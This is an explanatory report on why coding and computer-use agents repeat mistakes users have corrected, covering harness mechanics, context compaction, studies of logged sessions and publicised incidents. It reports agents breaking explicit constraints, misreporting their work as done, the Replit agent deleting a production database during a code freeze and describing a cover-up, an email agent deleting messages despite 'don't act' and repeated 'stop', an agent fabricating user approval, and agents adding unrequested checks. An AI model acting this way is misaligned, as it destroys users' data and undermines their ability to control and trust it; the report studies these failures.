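# Why coding and computer-use agents repeat mistakes that users have already corrected

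## What counts as repeating a corrected mistake

A coding agent or computer-use agent is a language model that uses tools to edit files, run commands or click on a screen, often for hundreds of steps. Users correct these agents as they work, but some corrections do not last. The agent agrees that it made a mistake, then later makes it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents keep information over long periods, describes the core persistence failure of coding agents as losing a project's conventions between sessions and repeating known mistakes.

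Whether an action counts as repeating a corrected mistake depends partly on what the user said. Explaining why the agent repeated the mistake requires knowing what was in the model's context when it acted.

### How a session works

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it input, runs the tools it calls and manages what goes into its context. Anthropic's Claude Code glossary calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. OpenAI's Codex and OpenCode are other harnesses. An agent is the model and harness together. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, defines it as a loop that uses a model plus tools, memory and feedback from the environment. Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, instead uses "agent" for the harness alone, comparing the model to a brain and the agent to a body. A complaint about "the agent" may therefore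 be about either the model or the harness.

Teaching slides from UT Austin show how one step passes through the layers. The model writes a request to run a project's tests. The harness checks the request against its policy and passes it on, and the operating system runs the tests. The result, two failures and fourteen passes, is then added to the model's context as text. The context is all the text the model can see when it produces its next step, and the context window is the maximum size of that text.

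How the context grows matters a good deal for corrections. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process in Codex. The harness first assembles a list of general instructions, tool definitions, a description of the agent's permissions, any standing instructions the user keeps in files, the current directory, and finally the user's message. The model either answers or requests a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the request and the output to the list, and sends the entire list back to the model. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. Each request to the server is stateless, meaning that the server relies on nothing from the previous one, so Codex has to send the history every time.

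A correction enters the list the same way. In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram and then objects that the bike shed is missing. The objection goes at the end of the list with the label "user", and everything the agent does afterwards goes below it.

A turn runs from the user's message to the agent's final reply, including any tool calls in between, and a session is one continuous conversation made up of turns. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* instead counts each round trip to the tools as a turn, so a request to fix the failing tests in one file takes four turns by that count and one by the glossary's. Users can correct the agent before a turn ends. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a correction typed while tools are running reaches the model as soon as those calls finish, before its next step.

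None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to text. They stay fixed while people use the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that makes the same mistake on a codebase after a hundred corrections. Features with names like "memory" don't change the weights either, since they look up stored text and put it in the context.

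The company behind the code editor Cursor does retrain its model, Composer, on what users do with it, using reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. But each update pools billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from many users. One person's remark about one repository contributes little to that update, and any effect comes through training in the next version of the model, not as a remembered instruction.

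Each new Claude Code session starts without the earlier conversation, so only saved text carries over. The harness loads an instruction file, CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which the user writes standing rules. It also loads the opening part of a file of notes that Claude has written from the user's corrections and preferences. A correction that is in neither file does not carry over automatically.

### The checkout session

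In an invented session, a user is building the checkout page of a web shop with an agent. The agent uses npm, a standard program for installing JavaScript packages, to install a library for the payment form. But the project uses pnpm, an alternative that keeps its own record of exact package versions. The user tells the agent to use pnpm in this repository and never npm. The agent apologises and reinstalls the library with pnpm.

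Next the agent proposes to test the form against a mocked payment service, a stand-in that accepts every card. The user refuses and tells it to use the payment company's real test service, which declines some cards and sometimes times out, as the live one does.

Then the user notices that a discounted price of 1.005 is rounded to 1.00 instead of 1.01. The agent's rounding function multiplies the price by 100, and in floating-point arithmetic the result is slightly less than 100.5, so it rounds down. The user rewrites the function by hand with exact decimal arithmetic and doesn't mention the change in the chat.

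Sixty tool calls later, the user asks for a discount-code field. The agent runs `npm install` to add a date library. When a payment test times out, it swaps in a mock. While tidying the pricing file, it puts back its old rounding function. The tests pass, and the agent reports that the work is done.

Each of these three acts is a repeat, because each meets four conditions:

1. The user corrected something the agent had done or proposed.
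2. The correction still holds.
3. A later step falls under the correction.
4. That step breaks it.

The three corrections reach the model differently. The remark about pnpm is a message. A refusal may also be a message, or the user may deny the agent permission to run a tool, in which case the model receives a rejection notice in place of the tool's output. When the user rewrites the function, the model receives no message from the user. Claude Code adds a note to the context when a file that the model has read changes on disk. Without such a note, the context contains only the agent's version of the function unless the agent rereads the file.

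*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a similar case from a real session, in which a developer wanted passwordless login. The agent reconfigured the cloud service that held the user accounts, which destroyed existing users' data. The developer objected very strongly, but the agent's next changes would have deleted the account store again, as the agent admitted once the developer pointed to the error.

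### Cases at the edge

Most published categories are broader than the one defined by the four conditions. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaving coding agents, has a class called specification drift, which covers failing to take in user feedback but also ignoring constraints, omitting details and editing excessively. It treats infinite loops separately, which suits this report because an agent can send the same malformed command ten times without any user having corrected it.

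A first violation of a standing rule doesn't count either, because the user has not yet corrected it. Suppose "never npm" had been in the instruction file from the start. The agent's first `npm install` would violate a constraint, meaning any requirement the user sets on how the work is done, but it would not repeat a corrected mistake. A second `npm install` after the user complained would. Tang and colleagues label both "developer constraint violation", so their count of violations is not a count of repeats. *AgentHabit* (2026), which scores agents on everyday tasks, comes closer to measuring repeats. One of its scales separates a known constraint that the agent never applied from a lapse that it repaired after a reminder and did not commit again. The scale also treats content that the user did not ask to change as a constraint, which would include the rounding function when the user asks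 for a discount-code field.

The second condition fails when users change their minds. If the user later says that a mock is enough for this week's demonstration, an agent that writes one is following instructions. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, distinguishes "mind changers", who change the goal midway, from "expert nitpickers", who correct the agent's output but keep the same goal. Nitpickers are the most common type, so repeated objections usually don't mean that the user wants something different.

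An agent can also make the opposite mistake by following a correction that no longer applies. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes experiments in which agents inherited notes stating a constraint that a newer record had replaced. The agents could open two records before deciding. When they chose the records themselves, their decision fitted the current record in 34 of 150 runs, compared with 145 of 150 when the experimenters steered them to the critical record. An agent that always followed everything a user had ever said would therefore never repeat a corrected mistake, but it would still make many errors.

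Scope causes more trouble, because users seldom state it. A request to keep the old variable style in one legacy file doesn't cover the file next to it, so an agent that writes modern code there isn't repeating a mistake. The pnpm rule covers the repository because the user said so. If the user had written only "use pnpm", it would be hard to tell whether the rule applied to their other projects. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns corrections into lasting rules. It extracts the scope, conditions and exceptions of each correction, leaves a rule inactive if its meaning stays ambiguous, and removes an existing rule only when the user explicitly retracts it.

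Circumstances may also change without anyone saying so. Suppose the user told the agent to stop running the payment tests because the test service was down. Once the service is back, running them is sensible because the reason for the correction is gone. The mock in the checkout session is different. The service had failed to respond there too, but the user had refused mocks outright and had chosen the real service partly because it can time out. An agent that suspects a refusal no longer applies can ask the user without violating the correction.

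A correction counts even if it is wrong. If the user's new rounding function contained an error, the agent should point it out, but silently restoring the old function would still be a repeat. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests agents on user edits that conflict with the task.

### Lost from the context, or present and not followed

The agent's second `npm install` could be a failure of retention or of compliance. It is a retention failure if the sentence about pnpm was no longer in the context when the model chose the command. The harness may have dropped the sentence when it replaced a long conversation with a shorter summary (compaction), or the user may have given the correction in an earlier session. It is a compliance failure if the sentence was still in the context, word for word, and the model produced `npm install` anyway. Putting the correction back in the context is an obvious repair for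 a retention failure, but for a compliance failure it only duplicates text the model already had.

The case of the hand-written rounding function fits the scheme a little awkwardly, since the correction may never have entered the context. It belongs with retention, because a model cannot follow a correction that isn't in its context.

Researchers have measured retention and compliance separately. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) defines retention as the share of a user's side constraints that survive compaction. To measure compliance, Zhou and colleagues collected 142 cases from one developer's sessions in which a correction could be matched with behaviour that violated it. They used the recurring cases to build 19 test tasks with 29 checks. Six models satisfied an average of 31.6% of the checks with no rules in the context, and 55.0% with all the developer's rules written out there. Zhou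 and colleagues call the failure of almost half the checks, even with the rules available, the access–compliance gap. Because the models passed about a third of the checks without seeing the rules, an agent that follows a correction has not necessarily retained it.

The two failures can be hard to tell apart in the same experiment. With Mem0, a memory system that retrieved up to five stored notes for each task, compliance was 42.5%. When a check failed, Mem0 may have retrieved the wrong notes, or it may have retrieved the right one and the model did not follow it.

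One way to separate them is to ask the model what it was told, since a model that can recite a rule has at least not lost it. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) did this with models that developed ideas over several turns under a fixed brief. The models restated the brief with 97.3% accuracy, but some of them still broke it, which the paper calls "knows-but-violates". The tasks involved no coding, and asking about the rules may itself remind the model of them in a way that ordinary work does not.

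Reading a session's log afterwards is less conclusive. Tang and colleagues had a language model assign causes to the failures in their logs, and two of their labels come close to the distinction: "context loss", where the agent did not carry earlier context forward, and "instruction-following failure", where it did not follow an instruction it had clearly received. The second is a residual label, used when the more specific causes do not explain a failure. A log also records what the user and agent wrote, which after compaction differs from what the model receives. The firm test is to read the text the harness sent for the step in question, but even that can fail. When Codex compacts a conversation, the shortened history it gets back now includes an encrypted item that stands for the model's understanding of what came before, and a user who inspects that item cannot tell whether it still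 includes "never npm".

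## What recorded coding sessions show

Agents often break instructions that users have plainly given them, and sometimes break the same one again after a complaint. Logs of real sessions contain examples of both. In the fullest study of such logs, Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories and counted breakdowns between developers and agents. Their results give a good picture of how agents handle instructions in everyday use, but they did not count how often agents broke an instruction again after a complaint.

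### How the study found breakdowns

Developers saved 14,789 of the logged sessions as text files with a tool called SpecStory and published them in their repositories. These sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 come from *SWE-chat*, where developers had opted in to public logging. About three in five sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor and the rest in a terminal, mostly with Claude Code. Because all the developers chose to share their logs, the sample over-represents early adopters and under-represents private projects and work inside companies. The data also can't be used to compare models, because SpecStory doesn't record which model was running and Anthropic's Claude models produced 94.9% of the labelled responses in SWE-chat.

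Each episode in the study is one breakdown that became visible because the developer objected. The data leave out breakdowns where the developer quietly rewrote the agent's code or gave up and closed the chat. In the checkout session, the restored rounding function would enter the data only if the user noticed it and complained. Tang and colleagues point out that people tend to complain about a broken rule but may simply fix a small bug in the editor. The share of rule-breaking in their results is therefore probably somewhat too high.

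OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, since a complaint in the eighth turn may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. It received the users' messages in full but only the beginning and end of long agent turns. The limit per agent turn ranged from 5,000 characters in short sessions to 500 in very long ones. For each breakdown, the model wrote a short record with at least one quotation from the log.

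This produced 29,896 records. The same model then checked whether the quotations supported each claim, and kept 16,118. The most common reason for rejection, at 35.68%, was that the record claimed the agent had not done something it might have done through tool calls missing from the log. In other rejected records, the model had labelled the agent's behaviour a problem although the developer had not objected to it.

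Two experts then read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them genuine. They also looked for missed episodes in 30 sessions and rated the coverage at 1.77 out of 2. When Tang and colleagues reran the whole procedure on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, they found 362 episodes, compared with 340 using GPT-5.4. The episodes therefore seem fairly reliable. But the filter is strict. Terminal sessions yielded only 0.051 episodes per user turn, while SWE-chat's own, looser measure counted pushback in 41% of turns.

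### What went wrong

The table gives the share of episodes with each kind of breakdown. The columns add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes have more than one label.

| What the agent did | All (%) | Editor (%) | Terminal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33 | 32.26 | 49.49 |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95 | 28.39 | 24.31 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58 | 20.36 | 26.66 |
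| Wrote faulty code | 17.82 | 22.89 | 8.49 |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56 | 12.78 | 9.30 |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20 | 11.50 | 7.80 |
| Issued a malformed command or tool call | 2.87 | 2.09 | 4.32 |
| Other | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.12 |

Constraint violations are the largest group, with about 6,200 episodes. In one, the developer wanted a minimal database change that would let a single column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Some violations are certainly repeats, since Tang and colleagues describe agents that kept asking for confirmation, or marking tasks as done without approval, after repeated pushback. The label doesn't separate repeats from first violations.

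In 27.56% of the episodes where an agent misreported its work, it had also violated a constraint. For example, an agent reported that it had met a condition when the required file was missing. A user who relies on the agent's summary could easily miss a repeated mistake of this kind.

The gap between editor and terminal is large, but the two groups differ in agents and tasks as well as interface, and terminal users tend to hand over broader jobs. The gap remains among SpecStory sessions alone, at 44.75% against 32.26%, so mixing two collections doesn't fully explain it.

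### What the cause labels can support

GPT-5.4 also assigned each episode a cause, or occasionally two.

| Cause | Share of episodes (%) |
|---|---|
| The agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received | 36.49 |
| Cannot determine | 26.85 |
| The instruction left too much open | 15.36 |
| The agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.11 |
| The agent chose to do more than the developer asked | 9.47 |
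| The agent did not carry earlier context forward | 4.30 |
| The agent's default behaviour overrode an explicit constraint | 2.44 |

Among episodes with a determinable cause, failure to follow a received instruction accounts for about half and context loss for about 6%. Because of how the model assigned these labels, they can't support the conclusion that agents usually have the correction in context and don't follow it.

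The labelling model worked from quotations in the log. Tang and colleagues say that direct evidence in the log supports 94.18% of the instruction-following labels. This evidence can establish only that the user gave the instruction and the agent broke it, not whether the instruction was still in the context many steps later.

The "context loss" label doesn't isolate failures of retention either. Under the labelling instructions, it applies whenever the agent contradicts something established earlier, whether it forgot or just didn't consult the earlier turns. The published examples are an agent that reverted to a previous interface style and one that deleted an item the developer had asked it to keep. Both look like repeats, and either could be a failure of retention or of compliance.

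The label for defaults, by contrast, is probably too narrow. It covers cases where the agent did what its training or common practice would suggest and the user had asked for something else. One agent added checks for unusual inputs to a script that the developer wanted kept minimal, even though the data had already passed validation. Another refused to use an available model, apparently because its own knowledge was out of date. The default is easy to recognise in these cases. When it isn't, a violation caused by the same kind of habit will probably be labelled as a general failure to follow an instruction.

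People also found the causes hard to judge. Two researchers independently labelled 100 episodes and agreed on the cause in 65% of them, their lowest agreement on any of the six questions. After they settled their differences, GPT-5.4 matched their answers 72% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with each other 60% of the time. Errors of this size matter most for the small categories. If a tenth of the episodes under "failed to follow an instruction" belonged under context loss, the share for context loss would rise from 4.30% to about 8%.

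An experiment can avoid the ambiguity because the experimenter controls what the model sees. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tests for "contextual stubbornness", in which a model keeps its earlier answer although its context supports a different one. It uses short question-answering tasks and two-turn dialogues that include evidence for the right answer. The paper's method strengthens the model's attention to that evidence and weakens the influence of user pressure. This improved results in five models, but they still often kept the wrong answer when pressure and evidence appeared together. So a model can fail to update even when the evidence is still in its context. These tests don't measure how often that happens during long coding sessions.

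### What happened afterwards

Most breakdowns did little lasting damage. In 90.50% of episodes, the harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, including the passwordless-login case. In *SWE-chat*, a language model rated 87.5% of sessions at 50 or above for success, which the paper treats as largely successful.

Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 1,504 episodes, or 9.33%. Among these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49% of cases and corrected itself in 2.99%. The second figure probably understates how often agents catch their own mistakes, because the study counts a breakdown only if the developer pushes back and so mostly misses mistakes that the agent fixed before anyone complained. Even after a visible resolution, the agent may cause the same problem again later.

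Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall number of episodes per user turn fell by 0.000264 a day, or about 0.12 over the whole period if the decline was steady. That is a large fall, given that editor sessions averaged 0.132 episodes per turn. Some of it may reflect the growing number of terminal sessions, which have a much lower rate. The models also changed during those months.

Constraint violations made up a growing share of the remaining episodes in both editor and terminal sessions. Violations could still have become less frequent. For example, if episodes fell from 20 to 10 per hundred turns while the share of violations rose from 30% to 45%, violations would fall from 6 to 4.5 per hundred turns. The trend suggests that agents have improved faster at diagnosing projects and writing working code than at keeping to what the user asked. Tang and colleagues suggest that training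 may reward passing tests, which is easy to measure, more than following a particular developer's rules, but they did not test this explanation.

Breakdowns also cluster in neighbouring sessions. Within a repository, the probability of a breakdown was 0.519 if the previous session had one and 0.336 if it did not. This doesn't show that agents repeat corrected mistakes from one session to the next, because the calculation counts any breakdown. For example, it would count a pair of sessions in which the agent wrongly uses npm on Monday and misunderstands a request for a discount-code field on Tuesday.

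Differences between repositories could produce a gap of this size even if nothing carried over between sessions. Suppose that half of all repositories have breakdowns in 20% of their sessions and the other half in 60%, perhaps because the code is harder or the developer complains more. Suppose also that each session is independent of the one before. A session with a breakdown is then more likely to come from a troubled repository, and so is the session that follows it:

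- after a breakdown: (0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.6²) / 0.4 = 0.50
- after no breakdown: (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.6 = 0.33

The figures for these invented repositories are close to the real ones, even though no correction was forgotten. Tang and colleagues also compared the kinds of breakdown in neighbouring sessions and found that each kind tended to recur. Malformed commands followed malformed commands about four times as often as expected by chance, and faulty code followed faulty code 1.61 times as often. This comparison comes closer to measuring repeated mistakes, but two constraint violations in a row may still involve unrelated rules.

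To calculate a repeat rate, researchers would have to list the corrections, decide how long each one applied, find the later steps it covered and count how many violated it. The episode records can't be used for this because they leave out corrections that the agent went on to follow, which belong in the denominator. Repeats can also go uncounted within a record, because the extraction instructions separate episodes by the constraint violated, the defect or the developer's corrective action. For example, the two attempts on the user accounts in the passwordless-login case form one episode.

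Other collections also record failures without counting successes. Zhou and colleagues collected 142 failures from 32 transcripts of about a million tokens each, and *Wink* drew its categories from hundreds of runs that users had marked with "Dislike".

### Reported cases

Public reports from users describe a sequence that the totals leave out, in which the agent makes a mistake, the user corrects it, and the agent makes it again. Each report is one person's account, usually without the full log, and people post when something has annoyed them. The reports show what a repeated mistake looks like, but they can't be used to judge how common such mistakes are.

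In the Cursor forum thread *Agent reverts my manual edits in between queries*, a user describes asking the agent for code that generates a piece of text, correcting the wording by hand, and then asking the agent to extend the feature. The agent often restored its own wording, and the user said this had been happening for many months.

Cursor replied that this was a known issue. It said that between turns, the harness gives the agent a list of the user's manual edits and an instruction to leave alone anything the user has reverted, but that this instruction is "a guideline, not a hard rule" for the model. If the mechanism worked as described in this user's sessions, the model had the corrected wording in its context but didn't follow the instruction.

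Lost edits can have other causes. A second user in the thread reported that earlier corrections to a file had vanished while some of Cursor's write operations were hanging or failing. That could be a fault in how the editor saves files, so the model may not be at fault. In another thread, *Cursor keeps changing my code on things that were working*, the user found across separate chats that asking for one fix undid earlier fixes. Cursor replied that a model may regenerate code near the part it is changing and lose an older fix, especially in long chats where earlier edits have fallen out of the context.

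*Why does Codex repeat the same mistakes?* describes a user's work with Codex on an AI product of more than 900,000 lines. The product was supposed to generate its replies with a model, and the user had told Codex not to use fixed response templates or keyword-triggered replies. The user reports giving Codex its constraints more than 20 times, and says it would acknowledge this one correctly, then bring back the same design as "fallback handling" or "guard blocks".

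This repeat is harder to spot than a second `npm install` because the agent brings back what the user forbade under a new name. It also shows that a rule in a file is not always enough. When the user had Codex inspect the repository, it found the rule in several places, including the guidance for agents. It is unclear whether those files were in the context during each violation, since the project had more than 2,000 documents and they could not all fit. The user suspected a recent change to the model or the service, because the problem had become much more noticeable over the previous week or so, but had no way to check.

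The correction was much more likely to be missing in a case from *Cursor Cache Issues, Context issue*. A user disliked the agent's solution, discarded the changes and deleted the chat, which also deleted the rejection. When the user asked for the same feature in a new chat, the agent built the same design again. Cursor replied that no hidden store of old conversations carries over. It said that a model tends to produce the same design from the same code and nearly the same request, and that the first agent's planning notes may also have steered the second towards it.

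In *Overly keen at running the code*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user objected to an agent running their program to look for a bug. The agent then wrote a plan in which the user would run the program, but ran it itself once the user approved the plan. The user added a rule to GEMINI.md, the project's instruction file, that the agent must never run the code. The agent tried again, then apologised for breaking the rule after the user cancelled the command and pointed out the error. The user's next post, introduced with "Another day, another set of wasted tokens", contains a second apology from the agent for the same violation.

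This meets all four conditions for a repeat. In its apologies, the agent named GEMINI.md and stated the rule correctly, so it had access to the rule by then. But the rule may not have been in its context when it chose the command, because the agent may have looked it up only in response to the user's complaint.

### The Replit database deletion

A much better-known incident is a weaker example of repetition. Replit's agent builds and runs software from a user's descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with it when it deleted the live database. Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). A code freeze, which bans all changes, was also in force. The national business press covered the deletion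 within days, and Replit's chief executive responded (Nolan, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, 2025).

The agent clearly violated a constraint, but the deletion counts as a repeat only if Lemkin had already corrected the agent for something the same rule covered. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page mentions "repeated instructions not to make changes", but a user can repeat an instruction before anyone has broken it. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* provides better evidence, listing "rogue changes" and "code overwrites" among Lemkin's complaints before the deletion came to light on the ninth day. The deletion was a repeat if Lemkin had responded to one of those by telling the agent to stop making unapproved changes, but a first violation if the freeze was a general precaution.

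The agent's explanation doesn't settle why it deleted the data. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and disregarded a directive to show all proposed changes first. It could state the directive afterwards, which suggests that the text was still available to it. But Lemkin's question about the deletion had mentioned the freeze and the lack of permission, and a model can produce a plausible confession from a question like that.

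## Corrections lost when the conversation is summarised

Compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary, is the best-studied way for a correction to disappear from the model's context. If the summary omits a rule such as "never use npm" and no file contains that rule, the agent no longer has it.

### How compaction works

The harness compacts the conversation when it fills a set share of the context window (*Lost in Context Compaction*). *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts that share at 90–95% in most harnesses. At 90%, a conversation in a 200,000-token window is compacted when it reaches 180,000 tokens.

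Other systems summarise the conversation at fixed intervals. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that both kinds of trigger ignore what the agent is doing. In their example, an agent had verified four facts for a hard search question, but a scheduled summary erased them and the agent guessed instead.

The harness then prompts a model, usually the one doing the work, to write a summary. The wording varies. Anthropic's default prompt covers anything that would help the agent continue, such as the current state and next steps, but doesn't mention the user's rules. The prompt used by OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has a heading for constraints and preferences, but the model is allowed to write "(none)" under it. In their prompt, Salle and colleagues asked for constraints "that should persist", which leaves the model to decide which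 ones those are.

That decision is hard because the model has to predict what the agent will need later. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about compaction in general, and it applies especially to prohibitions. An agent editing a pricing file needs the file's name for its next step. It needs "never npm" only when it is about to install something, which may be sixty tool calls away.

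The summary then replaces the history. In Salle and colleagues' setup, the new context holds only the harness's general instructions, the summary and a request to continue, so even the user's first message is gone. Some harnesses also keep the latest turns or the files in use. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, summaries of a 100,000-token history averaged 1/182 of its length. Summaries also hardly get longer as the history grows. One model wrote 672 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 857 for a 100,000-token history, so each remark in the longer one was much less likely to be included.

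Suppose the harness compacts the checkout session just before the user asks for a discount-code field. The project's files remain, including pnpm's record of package versions, from which a careful agent could work out which installer to use. The user's rounding function also remains, though the code may not show who wrote it or why. But the user's rejection of mocks exists only in the chat. If the summary records only that the payment tests are written and discount codes come next, an agent whose test times out has no reason to avoid a mock.

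A summary can also change an instruction. Chen and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The summary changed this to an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code. Such distortions were fairly rare in their coding and browsing tasks, where omissions made up about 90% of compaction failures.

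A false statement in a summary may persist, because the next summary builds on it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traced this in an agent that rewrote its notes after every step. Wrong claims stayed in the notes even after the agent had observed evidence against them. This detailed analysis covered only one run, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

### The deleted inbox

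In the best-known case of an instruction lost in compaction, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was using OpenClaw to tidy several email accounts. Willison (2026) quotes Yue's posts about the incident. Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small "toy" inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue wrote that during it the agent "lost my original instruction".

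Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. A minute later Yue wrote "Do not do that", and by 6:03 had told it to stop twice more. The agent carried on until Yue ran to the computer and ended the processes.

*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that a speaker at an industry conference later said the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox, although the commands in the screenshot spared recent messages. The explanation that the summary left out the instruction is Yue's own, and readers can't confirm it from the quoted posts because they don't include the summary.

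Compaction could explain the first deletions, which broke a constraint but didn't repeat a corrected mistake. It is a poor explanation for the deletions after "Do not do that", which were repeats, because that correction was only minutes old. The messages may not have reached the model while it was working through its commands, or it may have received them and continued anyway. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters pointed out OpenClaw's built-in response to a plain "stop". Yue's messages were longer and may not have activated it. Afterwards the agent apologised and saved the rule in MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction.

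*Lost in Context Compaction* recreates the incident with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The test inbox held 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the conversation at 100,000 tokens, so the agent could not read every email before compaction. The user's message asked for suggested deletions and said "don't act until I tell you to". The delete tool required no approval, so only this instruction restrained the agent. A script then sent replies such as "Keep going." and never authorised a deletion.

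The researchers ran the task until they had 20 compacted conversations, then continued each one five times with different replies, for a total of 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In the session shown in the paper, the summary dropped the rule and changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

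Losing the rule seems to be the main reason the agent deleted emails. It deleted them in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary left it out (37%). The 100 sessions share only 20 summaries, five of which kept the rule, so the sample is effectively smaller than 100.

When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of these, it wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step. Restating the rule prevented more than half of the failures, and in the rest the agent had the rule but did not follow it.

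### Which rules summaries keep

For a larger test, the researchers wrote 15 constraints, such as drafting emails without sending them, searching the web before every answer and using metric units. They inserted each constraint into 150 long histories: 50 of tool use, 50 of online research and 50 of ordinary chat. In the standard version, the constraint appeared once, in the user's first message, and began "For the rest of this session". The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the shortened history still included the constraint. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with all of them.

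The table gives the share of constraints that survived. The histories had about 100,000 tokens, except that those for GPT-5.4-mini had 220,000.

| How the history was shortened | Tool use (%) | Research (%) | Chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Selected words only (LLMLingua-2) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 4, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
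| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The paper's headline figure, that 17% of constraints survived on average, is the simple average of these 24 numbers. It includes two methods that write no summary and had little chance of keeping a rule from the first message. Without them, the average is 23%. Neither average describes any actual system well, since GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's prompt kept nearly everything in the research histories and almost nothing in the chats. The researchers built each chat by joining about 128 separate conversations, so the constraint was one remark among hundreds of user messages on changing subjects.

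Retention was higher in shorter histories, reaching about 90% on tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens. It also depended on where the constraint appeared. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, a constraint in a 100,000-token tool-use history survived 36% of the time at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. When the researchers halved the history, survival rose to 59% for a constraint at the start but barely changed for one at the end. They conclude that a constraint does better when it is close to the request for a summary, which comes last. A correction typed just before compaction therefore has a good chance of surviving it, but by the next compaction it will be earlier in the history and more likely to be lost.

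Repeating a constraint helped most over the first ten mentions and stopped helping by about thirty. Emphasis also helped somewhat. With gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's prompt, summaries of tool-use histories kept a bare constraint 9.1% of the time, compared with 22.0% for one introduced as important and 24.1% for one that was also said to apply to the whole session. This summariser is therefore likely to drop even a firmly worded correction.

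Asking the summariser directly to preserve every session-wide constraint worked better, but it still lost most of them on the chats, where retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.

To preserve corrections, the researchers used a separate small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to check each user message for lasting rules as it arrived. The model added a one-sentence version of each rule to a list, which the harness attached to the summary after each compaction. This constraint extractor kept 90.3% of constraints in the chats, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in research. Compliance, measured by a question with one answer that followed the constraint and one that broke it, rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Extraction took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens.

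It is less certain how well this would work for corrections. The extractor is instructed to skip "one-off corrections", discard doubtful cases, and keep a rule only if it would clearly still apply after an unrelated question several turns later. "Use pnpm in this repository and never npm" should meet that condition. "Don't mock this, use the real test service" might not, since it sounds like a remark about one test. The user rewrote the rounding function without comment, so there is no message to extract. The test constraints were much easier because most were general habits that explicitly applied to the whole session.

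### Losses over several summaries

A long session may go through many compactions. Salle and colleagues tracked what happened to rules across compactions in ProgramBench, a test in which an agent rebuilds a command-line program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The first message sets three rules against cheating: don't copy the original's code, don't use the internet, and write a new implementation rather than a wrapper around the original program. All the runs used OpenCode.

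Claude Sonnet 5 checked each summary for the three rules. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing Claude's verdicts and mostly agreed with them. Where they differed, Claude had usually marked a rule as present when the researcher could not find it, so the summaries may have lost slightly more rules than Claude's verdicts show.

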